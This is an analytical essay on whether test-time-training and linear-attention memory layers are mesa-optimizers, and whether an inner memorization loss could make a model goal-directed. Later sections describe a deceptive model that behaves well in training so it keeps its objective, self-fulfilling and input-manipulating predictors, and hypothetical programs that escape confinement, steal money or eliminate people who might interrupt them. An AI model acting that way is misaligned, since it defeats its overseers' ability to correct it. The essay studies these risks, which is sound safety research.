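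If fitting a regression is enough to make the memory a mesa-optimizer, then linear attention, Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Titans all qualify, and so does every ordinary transformer. They would qualify even before training, since the regression comes from the design of the layer. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), which builds on Wang and colleagues' framework, attributes the fitting to "the very structure of the recurrence". Hubinger and colleagues wanted the term to separate networks that optimize from networks that, like a bottle cap, serve a purpose without optimizing for it, and it can't do that if it covers nearly every sequence model.

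The two frameworks disagree about which objective a given layer has. Wang and colleagues treat Mamba-2 as a crude attempt at weighted least squares that ignores the overlap between keys. Behrouz and colleagues derive the same layer exactly, from the dot-product loss and a retention term. Mamba-2 can therefore be described as minimizing a squared error badly or as increasing a dot product well, and nothing in its code shows which description is right. Linear attention also fits two objectives. It is a series of steps on the dot-product loss, and it is also a single gradient step, starting from an empty memory, on the squared error of all pairs together. Since the objective depends on which framework is used to describe the layer, it would be strange to worry that the model is pursuing it.

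One could accept the broad label and say that every sequence model contains optimization, so the important question is what it optimizes for. I think that is reasonable, but we could then no longer use "mesa-optimizer" to pick out the models we should worry about.

Narrowing the label to layers that compute an error would include the delta-rule layers in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 and exclude attention. This would separate layers that correct an old entry from layers that append a new one, a difference with no obvious bearing on whether a model will pursue something its developers never intended.

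The regression description still predicts how layers fail, so it isn't empty in the way that a brick's objective is. Wang and colleagues tested several layers with no learned parameters on predicting the next step of an artificial 256-step sequence, which became slower and more predictable after the first quarter. Linear attention did worst, as the derivation suggests it should when keys overlap. Full least squares with equal weights kept making large errors after the change because it had no way to discount the old data. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the earlier keys no longer resembled the current ones and got little weight.

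### Rewriting a deep memory as linear attention

The examples so far have mostly been matrices, where a write is easy to picture, but deep memories look more like models in training. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* argues that they can be rewritten in the same way. Its Theorem 5.1 covers any memory whose last layer is linear with no bias, so that the layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Such a memory has the form M(x) = W h(x), where W is that matrix and h is all the earlier layers.

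Suppose the memory takes one gradient step of size η on some inner loss, and let g be the gradient of that loss with respect to the memory's answer at k. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is g h(k)ᵀ, so the last layer becomes

new W = W − η g h(k)ᵀ

The earlier layers change in the same step, from h to h′. Reading the updated memory with a query q then gives

W h′(q) + (−ηg)(h(k)·h′(q))

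The first term comes from W before the update. The second is what linear attention computes, a value, −ηg, times the overlap between a key, h(k), and a query, h′(q). Repeating the update for each token turns the last layer into its starting matrix plus a running sum of products of values and keys. Momentum changes only the values in that sum.

The paper presents this as an alternative to the idea that these layers memorize key-value pairs. But linear attention also stores values at keys, so the theorem alone gives no reason to stop describing the layers as memory. The evidence against memorization comes from the paper's experiments with trained models. The theorem does show that a gradient step on a deep memory's last layer is a write, with content −ηg and address h(k).

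How ordinary that write is depends on the loss. With the dot-product loss, g is −v, so the content is the value times the step size. LaCT and ViTTT, the two systems the paper rewrites in detail, both use this loss. With the squared error, g is M(k) − v, and the content becomes η(v − M(k)), which depends on what the memory already returns. In the two-number example, linear attention matches the delta rule if it stores 3 at A and −0.8 at B. The second write would have to store −2 if the first value had been 5, and 1 if the memory had been empty. Unlike ordinary linear attention, the rewritten version has to read the memory before it can compute what to add, so describing the update as a write doesn't remove the error correction.

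The addresses can move as well. For example, a deep memory might have just two weights, a and b, and return b × a × x for an input x. Both weights start at 1, and the network takes one step of size 0.1 toward storing 3 at key 1. The memory returns 1 before the update, so the error is −2 and each weight rises by 0.2. The memory then returns 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 at key 1. If only b had changed, it would return 1.2. The difference comes from a, which now turns a query of 1 into 1.2 before b multiplies it, and will do the same to key 1 at the next write. In a real deep memory, the address that a token writes to therefore depends on everything the memory has processed before it.

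The paper's appendix acknowledges that once the earlier layers change, the output is no longer a simple weighted sum over the history. Choosing the dot-product loss doesn't solve the problem. As Hu points out, this loss removes the error at the output, but the updates to the earlier layers still depend on the memory's current weights.

Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) show how large this gap is in *ParaTTT*. They wanted to run a deep memory on many tokens in parallel, as engineers already do with linear attention. They found that if the gradients at the earlier layers are given, those layers follow a form of linear attention and the last layer follows the gated delta rule. But the gradients depend on the memory's weights at every token, which are what the calculation is supposed to find. Their algorithm therefore starts with a guess, runs the linear rules, uses the result to improve the guess,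 and repeats. In its basic form, each pass is guaranteed to make one more token exact, so guaranteeing an exact result for 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 passes. In practice they use two passes and accept an approximation, while real linear attention is exact after one.

It is less clear whether the extra flexibility is worth having. At 340 million parameters, ParaTTT scored 41.9 on a test of recalling facts from web pages, while Gated DeltaNet scored 32.5. At 1.3 billion, the scores were 62.8 and 59.0. However, Loo and colleagues did not match the models for computation or memory size. The tests in *Secretly Linear Attention* suggest the flexibility does not help, since the paper's language model predicted text slightly better with the earlier layers frozen.

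### Reading between the keys

A hash table, a common data structure for lookups, returns exactly what a program stored under a key and returns nothing for any other key. Fast-weight memories always return something. At (0, 1), the three memories in the table above return different numbers because their losses fit the same data differently.

A deep memory goes further, because its output can vary nonlinearly between keys, which a matrix's can't. *WAM-TTT* (2026), which describes a robot controller that adapts by watching videos of people, notes that the exact linear-attention formula holds only for a linear memory. The deep memory the robot uses has a "smooth, learned attention-like readout" instead. Changes to its earlier layers also change which keys it treats as similar. Predicting what it would return for a new query therefore requires knowing how the memory fits the writes, as well as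 what was written.

Interpolation is a good reason not to call the memory a hash table, but a weaker reason not to call it a data structure. Attention also blends its entries, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a "continuous-valued lookup table". Printed logarithm tables were lookup tables too, even though people interpolated between their entries. Interpolation shows that the memory generalizes from what it has stored, but not that it is goal-directed.

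For a matrix memory, the update can be described equally well as a write to a data structure or as an optimization step on a memorization objective. Both descriptions give the same numbers at every step, so no experiment on the layer's inputs and outputs could distinguish them. "A write that fades old entries and corrects the one at this key" fully describes the update in Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3.

For a deep memory that updates all its layers, the write description is still true but much less informative. Finding what the layer wrote, and at what address, requires working through the gradient step, and the shortest way to specify that step is to state the loss and the network it applies to. Describing the update as optimization also suggests changes to try, such as more steps, smaller batches or a different loss. Sun and colleagues began with a TTT layer that was exactly linear attention and had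 a perplexity of 15.23. Adding normalization and a shortcut connection inside the memory lowered it by 1.22, and taking fresh gradients every 16 tokens, instead of computing them all from the starting memory, lowered it by another 1.70. They say that both changes would have been hard to find without thinking of the layer as a learner.

The linear-attention description has also been useful to engineers. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* used it to work out when a memory's updates can run in parallel, which made the layer up to four times faster. Each description is worth using where it makes a layer easier to predict or improve. Even for the deepest of these memories, the optimization description adds only a better account of how well the memory stores and recalls, which would be useful to know about any data structure.

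## Do trained networks depend on the inner loss being lowered?

If a model had the goal of lowering its inner loss, lowering the loss further should help the model and raising it should hurt. Junchen Liu and colleagues tested both in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. Lowering the loss further made their models worse at their tasks, while models built to raise it worked about as well as the originals. They take this as evidence against the usual view that these layers memorize keys and values. The results also seem to count against calling the inner loss a goal, though the tests show less than they appear to.

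### Reversing the inner loop

The researchers used three models. The first is a language model with 760 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text and tested on books. The second, with 114 million parameters, receives two images of a scene and produces the view from a different position. The third is an image classifier with 90 million parameters. The first two use LaCT, a design that updates a deep memory one large block of tokens at a time, and the classifier uses a related design called ViTTT. All three lower the dot-product loss, −v·M(k), rather than the squared error.

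Liu and colleagues tried to lower the inner loss further by having trained language and view-synthesis models take more gradient steps at each write. The inner loss usually fell, but the results on both tasks got steadily worse.

For the ascent test, they reversed the sign of every memory update and trained new models from scratch, so the surrounding network could adapt. They also trained models that read the memory with the key instead of the query. In ordinary attention, that change hurts performance a lot because each token then mostly attends to itself.

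| Version | Language: perplexity (lower is better) | View synthesis: image match in dB (higher is better) | Image classifier: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |
| Only the last layer updated | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| Plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

The last two rows come from a series of six simplifications, each added to the previous ones. The first, which stops updating the memory's earlier layers, gave the best result on all three tasks. After the sixth, only plain linear attention remains.

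The paper gives two figures for how much the full reduction to linear attention worsens the language model's perplexity. The introduction reports 0.87 points and describes this as the full model's lead, but 0.87 is the gap from the best variant. The gap from the original model is 0.37, which the results section rounds to 0.4. For view synthesis, linear attention is 0.24 dB behind the best variant and 0.21 dB behind the original. On images, it is 0.09 percentage points behind the best variant and 0.20 ahead of the original.

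Nearly all of the language model's decline in performance comes from the sixth simplification, which raised perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80. This simplification removes orthogonalization, a step that evens out the strength of the different directions in an update so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. The form of the update therefore made a clear difference to this model's performance, although its sign did not.

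### Why more steps made things worse

Extra steps can lower the dot-product loss and still make recall worse. For a matrix memory, two steps on this loss are the same as one step of twice the size. In the two-number example, two steps per write would raise the answer at B from 2.8 to 5.6, further from the stored value of 1.

LaCT has a deep memory and rescales the memory's weights after every update, so extra steps don't simply double the answer. But its loss still rewards answers for being large and pointing in the right direction, rather than for being accurate. The test therefore doesn't show that more accurate memorization hurts.

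The extra steps also put the models outside their training conditions. The outer loop had trained the slow weights to work with a particular number of steps, and changing that number changes what the rest of the network receives. Liu and colleagues give this explanation themselves, based on treating the layer as linear attention, but it would apply equally well to a layer that really was memorizing.

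Loo and colleagues found a similar result with ParaTTT, where extra passes approximate the same gradient steps more closely rather than adding more steps. Their models did best with about as many passes as they had used in training, and a model trained with two passes got slowly worse when given more. Training with five passes raised the score for recalling facts from web pages from 41.9 to 45.0, but it made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage, raising perplexity from 26.93 to 28.44. More accurate inner optimization can therefore help with recall if the outer loop has trained the network to use it, but it doesn't help on every task.

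### Why gradient ascent worked

With a dot-product loss, replacing v with −v reverses the whole gradient, so raising the loss for v is the same update as lowering it for −v. This holds for a deep memory as well as a matrix. The outer loop trains the projection that produces v, so it can reverse the sign there and recover the original layer. It could also keep the values unchanged and reverse the signs of two other sets of slow weights, the starting weights of the memory's last layer and the weights that carry the memory's output to the rest of the network.

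Hu argues in reply to the paper that equal results for ascent and descent do not necessarily distinguish between competing accounts of the inner loop. Liu and colleagues also recognize that the learned projection can compensate for the change of sign, but they still count the result as evidence against memorization. That seems wrong, because a layer that stores −v at a key has memorized just as much as one that stores v.

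Because of the symmetry, ascent and descent should do equally well on average if the relevant weights are as likely to start out positive as negative. The gap of 0.24 in perplexity between them would then come from ordinary variation between training runs. The gap between the original and plain linear attention is only about 50% larger, so it is weak evidence that the more complicated memory works any better.

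A squared-error loss would make a harder test. Its update depends on the memory's current answer as well as on v, and the outer loop can't reverse the sign of that answer by negating v. No experiment is needed to work out what happens in a simple case. Suppose a network keeps writing the same value at the same key, which has length 1. Each gradient step then changes the answer by η times the error before it:

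error after descent = (1 − η) × error before

error after ascent = (1 + η) × error before

With η = 0.5, ten writes by descent shrink the error to about a thousandth of its original size, while ten writes by ascent make it about 58 times larger. Negating the value doesn't stop ascent from diverging. Starting from an empty memory with a value of 1, descent moves the answer to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, while ascent with the value negated moves it to 0.5, 1.25 and then 2.375.

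This derivation applies to a matrix memory with no forgetting. A trained model might reduce the damage from ascent by learning small steps, fast forgetting or keys that rarely overlap. The normalization in TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP also stops the error from growing without limit. But a model with a dot-product loss would not need any of these for that purpose, because ascent does not cause the same damage there.

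Liu and colleagues did not test Titans or Atlas, which use squared error, but they expect their results to extend to both. Hu's reply covers squared-error models that were already trained, so it doesn't provide the missing ascent test.

The image classifier would have been a weak test even with the squared error, because it makes only one write, so errors can't build up from one write to the next. *Vision-TTT* (2026) notes that ViTTT computes its gradients over the whole image at once, which reduces it to a variant of linear attention.

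### Reading without a query

The result with keys in place of queries is harder to dismiss. In the two-number example, the delta rule with a step size of 1 returns exactly 1 at B after writing 1 at B. If such a layer always read its memory at the key it had just written, it would get back the value it had just computed and no information about earlier tokens. Linear attention instead returns 2.8 at B, of which 1.8 comes from what it stored at A. So a dot-product memory can work without separate queries because its recall is imprecise.

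This is evidence that the tested models don't use their memories as exact lookup tables. It is weaker evidence about squared-error memories, which correct the answer at the current key. The three measures in the table also don't isolate recall, since a model can predict most words in a book without looking up any fact from an earlier chapter.

Liu and colleagues also plot the queries and keys of a trained view-synthesis model in two dimensions and find them in largely separate clusters. They argue that the memory can't retrieve reliably if the network reads from it with queries unlike any of the keys it used to write to it. The paper has no matching plot for ordinary attention, which also computes queries and keys with separate projections, so it is hard to judge how unusual the separation is.

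More seriously, neither set of experiments includes a model whose memory never writes, so we can't tell how much the language model relied on its memory. LaCT language models also use attention over a window of recent tokens. When Loo and colleagues trained a 340-million-parameter LaCT model without that attention, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 463, against 26.6 for Gated DeltaNet. This is partly because the memory writes thousands of tokens at a time, so it can't help with the most recent ones. Still, if a model relies mostly on attention, many changes to its memory will look harmless. By contrast, the TTT-Linear models in which Hu stopped all writes clearly needed their memories.

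### MesaNet: minimizing the inner loss at every token

If lowering the inner loss is useful, a layer that minimizes it completely should do better than one that takes a single step. Von Oswald and colleagues built MesaNet to do this. At every token it computes what the least-squares memory from the previous section would return, with forgetting added. That memory minimizes

½ Σ ζᵢ‖Mkᵢ − vᵢ‖² + ½ Tr(MΛMᵀ)

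The weight ζᵢ shrinks as a pair gets older, at a rate that depends on the text. The second term penalizes large weights in the memory.

The layer keeps the same two running sums as before, here called G (for vkᵀ) and H (for kkᵀ), and fades both over time. Its answer to a query is

G(H + Λ)⁻¹q

Computing the inverse directly would be slow, so the layer uses the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a rough solution and improves it step by step. With no steps, the answer is Gq, which is linear attention with forgetting. Adding steps moves the layer from linear attention to the exact minimum.

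The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, using 30 solver steps for MesaNet. They gave every model the same architecture outside its sequence layers and the same data in the same order, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The recall column gives the average score on six tests of finding information in a given text.

| Layer | What the inner loop does | Perplexity | Recall |
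|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | One step on the dot product, with forgetting | 10.99 | 39.6 |
| DeltaNet | One step on the latest squared error | 11.01 | 40.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | The same, with forgetting | 10.89 | 39.5 |
| MesaNet | Minimizes the squared error over all pairs | 10.83 | 41.8 |

MesaNet's perplexity was only about 1.5% lower than that of gated linear attention. The gain was larger on recall, though a transformer scored 52.3 there. On reasoning tests that need little context, MesaNet scored slightly below gated linear attention, 50.5 against 51.4. Better optimization therefore seems to help mainly on tasks that depend on the memory. It also takes more computation, since 30 solver steps require very roughly 30 times the arithmetic of a linear attention layer. Because MesaNet stores H as well as G, some of its advantage may simply come from having a larger memory.

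Von Oswald and colleagues also took a model trained with 30 steps and reduced the number during use. It predicted text less well, especially late in a passage. This test has the same weakness as the extra-steps test, because the model had only trained with 30 steps. So they also trained separate 400-million-parameter models with fewer steps. Their loss was only slightly higher until the number of steps fell to five, where it rose substantially.

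A mismatch between training and use can't explain that rise, so the network seems to depend on the inner problem being solved reasonably well. But training uses the same solver to compute the outer loop's gradients. The five-step model therefore learned from less accurate gradients too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

An earlier version of the layer also found the exact minimum, but it couldn't train with forgetting, and its perplexity was about 3.2 points, or 23%, higher. This gap is far larger than any difference in the table, so choosing a good inner problem mattered much more than solving it precisely.

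### Atlas: fitting a window of tokens

Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, changed the inner problem in a different way. Atlas has a small deep network as its memory, like Titans, but each update lowers the error over the last c tokens instead of only the latest one:

Σ γᵢ‖M(φ(kᵢ)) − vᵢ‖²

The model computes the weights γᵢ from its input, so it can ignore tokens in the window that don't seem worth storing. The function φ expands each key with products of its own entries, so the memory can store more keys without interference.

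A window can also correct errors caused by earlier writes. In the two-number example, the write at B left an error of 0.48 at A. If the window still includes A, the next update's loss contains that error, so its gradient includes a term that pushes the output at A back toward 3. Atlas also replaces plain gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer based on the same orthogonalization that LaCT uses.

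With 760 million parameters and 30 billion training tokens, Atlas reached a perplexity of 18.92 on Wikipedia text, compared with 20.04 for Titans and 21.18 for Gated DeltaNet. At 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 14.97, 15.60 and 16.42. Von Oswald and colleagues criticize these comparisons for taking baseline results from earlier papers that used a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and for using one learning rate for every model.

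Behrouz and colleagues tested versions of Atlas itself, which avoids the problem with borrowed baselines. Shrinking the window to a single token raised perplexity from 19.97 to 21.98 and lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests from 52.8% to 49.3%. Replacing Muon with plain gradient descent, a less powerful optimizer, made little difference, improving perplexity to 19.65 and lowering accuracy to 52.6%.

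Atlas is weaker evidence than it may appear that lowering the inner loss is what matters. A wider window replaces the loss with one that covers more of the text, rather than lowering the same loss further. The gain shows that people can design better and worse inner losses for predicting text.

### A goal, a means or a parameterization?

If a model's goal were a low squared error, its slow weights could achieve it by making every value zero and starting the memory at zero. The inner loss would then be zero at every token. The outer loop controls all of those weights, but it doesn't push them toward this solution, because a memory full of zeros is useless for predicting the next word. Training favors a lower inner loss only to the extent that it lowers the outer loss.

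For squared-error memories, lowering the inner loss is best seen as a means to better prediction and recall. MesaNet's results suggest that it helps prediction a little and recall somewhat more, though the gains eventually diminish. A designer can expect to gain more by choosing what the memory fits than by improving the fit.

For dot-product memories, even calling the inner loss a useful means is too strong. The outer loop can make the same layer raise or lower the loss by changing the sign of the values, so the loss is only a convenient way of writing down the update. All three models that Liu and colleagues tested have dot-product memories, so their results shouldn't be applied to Titans without a further experiment. One could train a squared-error memory from scratch with its updates reversed, keeping the step sizes and forgetting fixed at levels that work for descent. If that model predicted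 and recalled text as well as the original, the case for calling the squared error even a useful means would be much weaker.

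## Could a memorization loss steer what the system does to the world?

A memory can optimize without being goal-directed. Being goal-directed means choosing outputs for their expected effects on the world outside the computation, and lowering a loss does not require that. Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, a forum post, separates the two ideas. (Joar Skalse also co-wrote the 2019 mesa-optimization paper.)

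Some programs are optimizers because they solve a formal optimization problem. A linear program solver, for example, finds the highest or lowest value of a linear function under linear constraints. People are optimizers in a different sense, because they reliably push their surroundings in a particular direction. A system can be either kind without being the other. A linear program solver connected to a video game would have no particular tendency to win. A simple reinforcement learning agent that looks up its moves in a table would learn to win, though it runs no optimization algorithm internally. Skalse suggests reserving "goal-directed" for systems that optimize their environment. Systems that only solve formal optimization problems can be called solvers.

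Skalse wrote the post because some safety arguments move from one idea to the other without justification. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes software whose search for a solution becomes so sophisticated that it produces a plan to acquire more computing power and eliminate people who might interrupt it. Skalse objects that a more powerful search does not by itself make a program start choosing outputs for their effects on the world. It would be the same mistake to conclude that a model has a goal just because its memory lowers a loss at every token.

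An early commenter in the thread accepts the distinction but warns against complacency about solvers. The commenter defines an agent as an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions. The commenter thinks deception probably requires an agent, but a misaligned objective requires only a solver, since every search has an objective. If that objective is wrong, the system may stay competent in a new situation while optimizing for the wrong thing.

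In the AXRP interview, Hubinger described a deceptive model as one that realizes it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change its objective. It then pursues that objective once nobody can correct it. Such a model has to choose outputs for their effect on its own future, and nothing in the memory's update chooses outputs that way.

The point about misaligned objectives applies in a milder form. Suppose the outer loop has trained a model on novels, and the value projection picks out features that help predict novels. Given a spreadsheet, the memory would store those same features just as accurately, although they might be useless there. Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, calls this kind of failure in a predictor "a capability problem, not a safety problem", because the result is bad predictions until training fixes them. Hubinger is more concerned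 about late corrections. He argued on AXRP that a system that keeps learning still has to respond to each new input before anyone can correct it, and some actions can't be undone. Poor recall, like any other bug, could contribute to a disaster in this way.

### What the loss scores and what its gradient reaches

The slow weights compute both the key and the value from a token the model has already read, so both are fixed by the time the layer computes the inner loss. The next token doesn't appear in that loss. The losses in Atlas and MesaNet cover many tokens, but only ones the model has already read.

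Byrnes calls guesses of this kind "postdiction", because the answer already exists when the system guesses. The system can't make its guess correct by influencing the answer, whereas someone who has predicted the winner of tomorrow's match could try to fix it. Byrnes makes this point about training whole models on existing data, but it applies at least as well to a memory, whose target the network has already computed.

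The gradient is just as limited, because it treats the key and value as constants and changes only the memory's weights. Those changes affect what the model outputs later, since the surrounding network reads from the memory. But the formula has no term for that effect, so the layer would make the same update whether the effect was good, bad or nonexistent. What one memory returns can also alter the keys and values that reach memories in later layers, and the formula has no term for that either.

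To prefer one future over another, a system must estimate what would follow from each possible output and rank the results. A network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best, an example from Hubinger and colleagues, does both. The memory's update does neither. The memory might well contain information about consequences, for instance if the text included the fact that a red button opens a door, but the update treats this like any other content. A commenter in Skalse's thread points out that a solver would look goal-directed if someone encoded the workings of the world in a logical formula and asked the solver for actions that achieve some aim. So a lot depends on the problem the solver is given, and the memory's problem is always to return v at k.

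In the same thread, Demski commented that Skalse's distinction is essentially the one in *Selection vs Control*, with goal-directed systems on the control side. This is a possible difficulty for the argument, because the delta rule resembles a thermostat and so could count as goal-directed. But even if the delta rule is a controller, it controls only the memory's own answers, which are inside the model, whereas a thermostat changes the temperature of a room.

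DeepMind's (2022) announcement of the paper *Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. If a model's outputs began to have completely different effects but the same tokens kept arriving, its memory would make exactly the same writes.

### Does the boundary hold in a physical machine?

One commenter in Skalse's thread rejects the whole distinction. The commenter argues that programs run on physical machines, not in an abstract mathematical space, so every solver already acts on its environment, starting with its own circuits. On this view, a harmless solver is a goal-directed system that engineers have managed to confine, and the confinement may fail.

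Skalse replies by comparing a computer that solves large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The two are clearly different, and the harmless one might even be the better solver. Another commenter adds that running any program changes the world in some way, but a goal-directed system systematically brings about a particular state of its environment. If all of a program's feedback comes from inside the computer, only states inside the computer get optimized.

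A harder case in the thread is a program that searches for faster programs to solve its problem. It might find one that makes its circuits emit radio signals, uses them to reach a nearby router, steals some money and buys better hardware, because that would be the fastest way to get the answer. Skalse says whether this could happen depends on the design. A fast-weight memory has a fixed update rule and does not search for other programs to run, so the example doesn't apply to it.

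A hardware fault could still affect the loss. In a row-hammer attack, for example, a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring cells. A series of writes could, in principle, corrupt a stored value and so reduce the inner loss. Byrnes argues that gradient descent gives some protection because it differentiates only the operations that engineers intended. If an update happened to cause a useful fault, the next update would be as likely to undo it as to strengthen it. Trial and error lacks this protection because it keeps whatever improves the measured score. The inner loop is protected because it computes its gradient from a formula, but an outer loop that selects models by their results may not be.

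### Predictors that influence their own inputs

Two years earlier, Byrnes had been more worried. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (Byrnes, 2019) considers a powerful system that learns by guessing hidden parts of its data. Engineers ask it to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", then train it on journal articles about whatever material it names. The system is choosing between pyrite and hematite, and has learned that articles on pyrite tend to be confusing and articles on hematite clear. If it scores each answer by how plausible the whole continuation seems, including the articles, the confusing ones will count against pyrite. It would then answer "hematite" partly because of what the engineers will do next, although nobody trained it to influence them.

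A commenter called interstice replied that this reasoning is inconsistent. If the system has learned that the answer "pyrite" leads to articles on pyrite, and that those articles are confusing, then it should predict a confusing article, and seeing one is no evidence against pyrite. Interstice also argued that gradient descent wouldn't reward manipulation. If a model predicts a law about potatoes and the text is about corn, the update makes "corn" more likely. A strange output that would make later text easier to predict is still a bad prediction of the current text, so the update discourages it.

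Byrnes agreed that the reasoning was illogical, but thought that a system relying on rules of thumb might make the mistake anyway, as people do. By 2021 Byrnes regarded it as one reasoning error among many, which learning would probably correct. A commenter on the 2021 post argued that training might still produce a deceptive model just because such a model is simple, even if nothing rewards deception. Byrnes answered that predicting existing data doesn't require planning in the real world, so a model that can't plan would probably be simpler still. Neither side had experiments to settle this.

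The dispute is about whole models. To make the solar cell mistake, a system must compare possible continuations before it answers, and the memory's update never does this. I think interstice's argument settles the question for the inner loop, even if it leaves some doubt about the surrounding network.

Feedback can still change a predictor's behavior even when nothing rewards the change. In another of Byrnes's examples, people secretly watch a system's stock predictions. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Predictions of a rise therefore come true more often, and the system gradually stops predicting falls. Each update is an ordinary correction toward what happened, yet the system drifts toward self-fulfilling predictions. A memory that stores a model's own writing could take part in a similar loop.

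### A text agent that reads its own log

Suppose an agent keeps a work log. At each step it adds a line, which is the next thing it reads. It can write a stock line, such as "no change", or a specific line about what it has just found. The memory is a single number w, and both lines have the key 1. The stock line has the value 3, and this time the specific line would have the value 5. The memory currently returns 3, so the inner loss would be 0 for the stock line and ½ × 2² = 2 for the specific one.

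What the agent writes depends partly on what it reads from the memory. Let p(w) be the probability that it writes the specific line. At w = 3 this is 0.5, and it rises at a rate of 0.6 per unit of w. The expected inner loss on the next line is

J(w) = p(w) × ½(w − 5)² + (1 − p(w)) × ½(w − 3)²

and its derivative at w = 3 has two parts:

from fitting the line: p(w)(w − 5) + (1 − p(w))(w − 3) = −1

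from influencing which line arrives: p′(w) × [½(w − 5)² − ½(w − 3)²] = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

The inner step uses only the part of the derivative that comes from fitting. After a line arrives, the layer differentiates the loss on that line, and the average gradient over the two possible lines is −1. Subtracting this gradient raises w, which makes the specific line more likely next time, even though that line is harder to store. A learner that also accounted for its influence on which line arrives would add 1.2, giving a full derivative of −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. It would therefore lower w, making the stock line more likely and the lines it receives easier to memorize.

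If p fell as w rose, the ordinary inner step would make the stock line more likely. But this would be an accident of how the surrounding network uses the memory, like the drift in the stock example.

Outer training can account for how the agent's outputs affect its later losses, which the inner step leaves out. Suppose developers train the agent on whole episodes of ten lines, and the outer loss is its total error in predicting the lines it reads. For simplicity, say that each specific line adds 2 to the loss, because it contains something new, and each stock line adds nothing. An agent that always writes specific lines has a total loss of 20, and one that always writes "no change" has a loss of 0. If the outer loop compares total losses, or credits each output with its later effects, as reinforcement learning often does, it will favor slow weights that keep the log bland. The formula for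 the memory's update would stay the same.

This agent would influence its inputs to lower the outer loss, and easily stored lines would help only because they were easier to predict. An ordinary transformer with no fast-weight memory could learn to do the same from the same training. Standard language-model training gives a model no opportunity to learn this, because the text already exists and the model's predictions don't affect the next token. A model has that opportunity when developers train it on the consequences of its own outputs.

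### When an outer loop reveals the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether adding an outer loop can have this effect. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. An incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learning algorithm would not learn to exploit it even with plenty of capacity and training, and revealed if it would.

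In their simplest test, a learner has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier to predict.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Whatever that move was, defecting earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating. But always defecting averages −0.5 points per round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its reward in the current round, so it should learn to defect.

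Ordinary learners passed both tests, almost never exploiting the hidden incentive. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this addition, learners often failed, especially when the population was large and replacement was frequent. The inner learning rule was still shortsighted, but the outer loop selected learners that had made their own later problems easier.

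To find out why, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used reinforcement learning to maximize reward summed over several rounds. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the sum covered more than one round. A longer time horizon was therefore enough to reveal the incentive, but it wasn't the only cause, since population-based training produced failures even with an interval of one round. The researchers suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so cooperation tends to go with higher reward. This correlation also led to cooperation under Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop. Q-learning agents mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from starting conditions that the researchers had set up for the purpose. The correlation can't affect the memory's update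 in the same way, because the update doesn't estimate the value of actions.

The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although agents in one setting with 10 learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

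It did not work in a larger simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. It caused more of this shift only once accuracy passed 60%, and caused less below that level. The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so the result shows that an outer loop can increase such a shift, but not how often real recommenders cause one.

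A shortsighted inner loss therefore doesn't guarantee a shortsighted system. But the experiments don't suggest that the inner loss becomes the system's goal. The learners that failed the prediction test incurred a higher loss at first in exchange for a lower one later, which a step to reduce the current loss would never favor. Population-based training also has unusual control over the learners because it copies their parameters directly. The outer loop of a fast-weight language model usually trains on fixed text, where this incentive is absent.

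### A test for steering

If an inner loss steers what an agent does, then changing that loss while keeping the outer loss fixed should change the agent's actions so that it encounters more inputs that are easy to store under the new loss. Liu and colleagues made roughly this kind of change to the inner loss when they reversed the sign of the memory's updates and retrained their models. But those models processed fixed text and images, so they could not influence their later inputs.

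A better test would give an agent two equally useful tools, one that returns numerical codes and one that returns prose. One group of agents would have an inner loss that ignores most of the differences between codes, which makes codes easy to store. Another group would have a loss that does the same for prose. The experimenters would need to hold the value projections fixed, because the outer loop could otherwise rearrange the values and cancel the difference. If the first group came to prefer the tool that returns codes and the second group came to prefer the other, the inner loss would be affecting their actions.

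That alone wouldn't show that either group was seeking easy inputs. An agent that remembers codes better might choose them because they help with its task, so the reports should contain nothing the task requires. The preference might also be a habit the agents drifted into. Following DeepMind's definition, the experimenters could swap the tools' reporting styles and let the agents continue learning. Agents that seek easy inputs should switch tools, while agents acting from habit would have no particular reason to.

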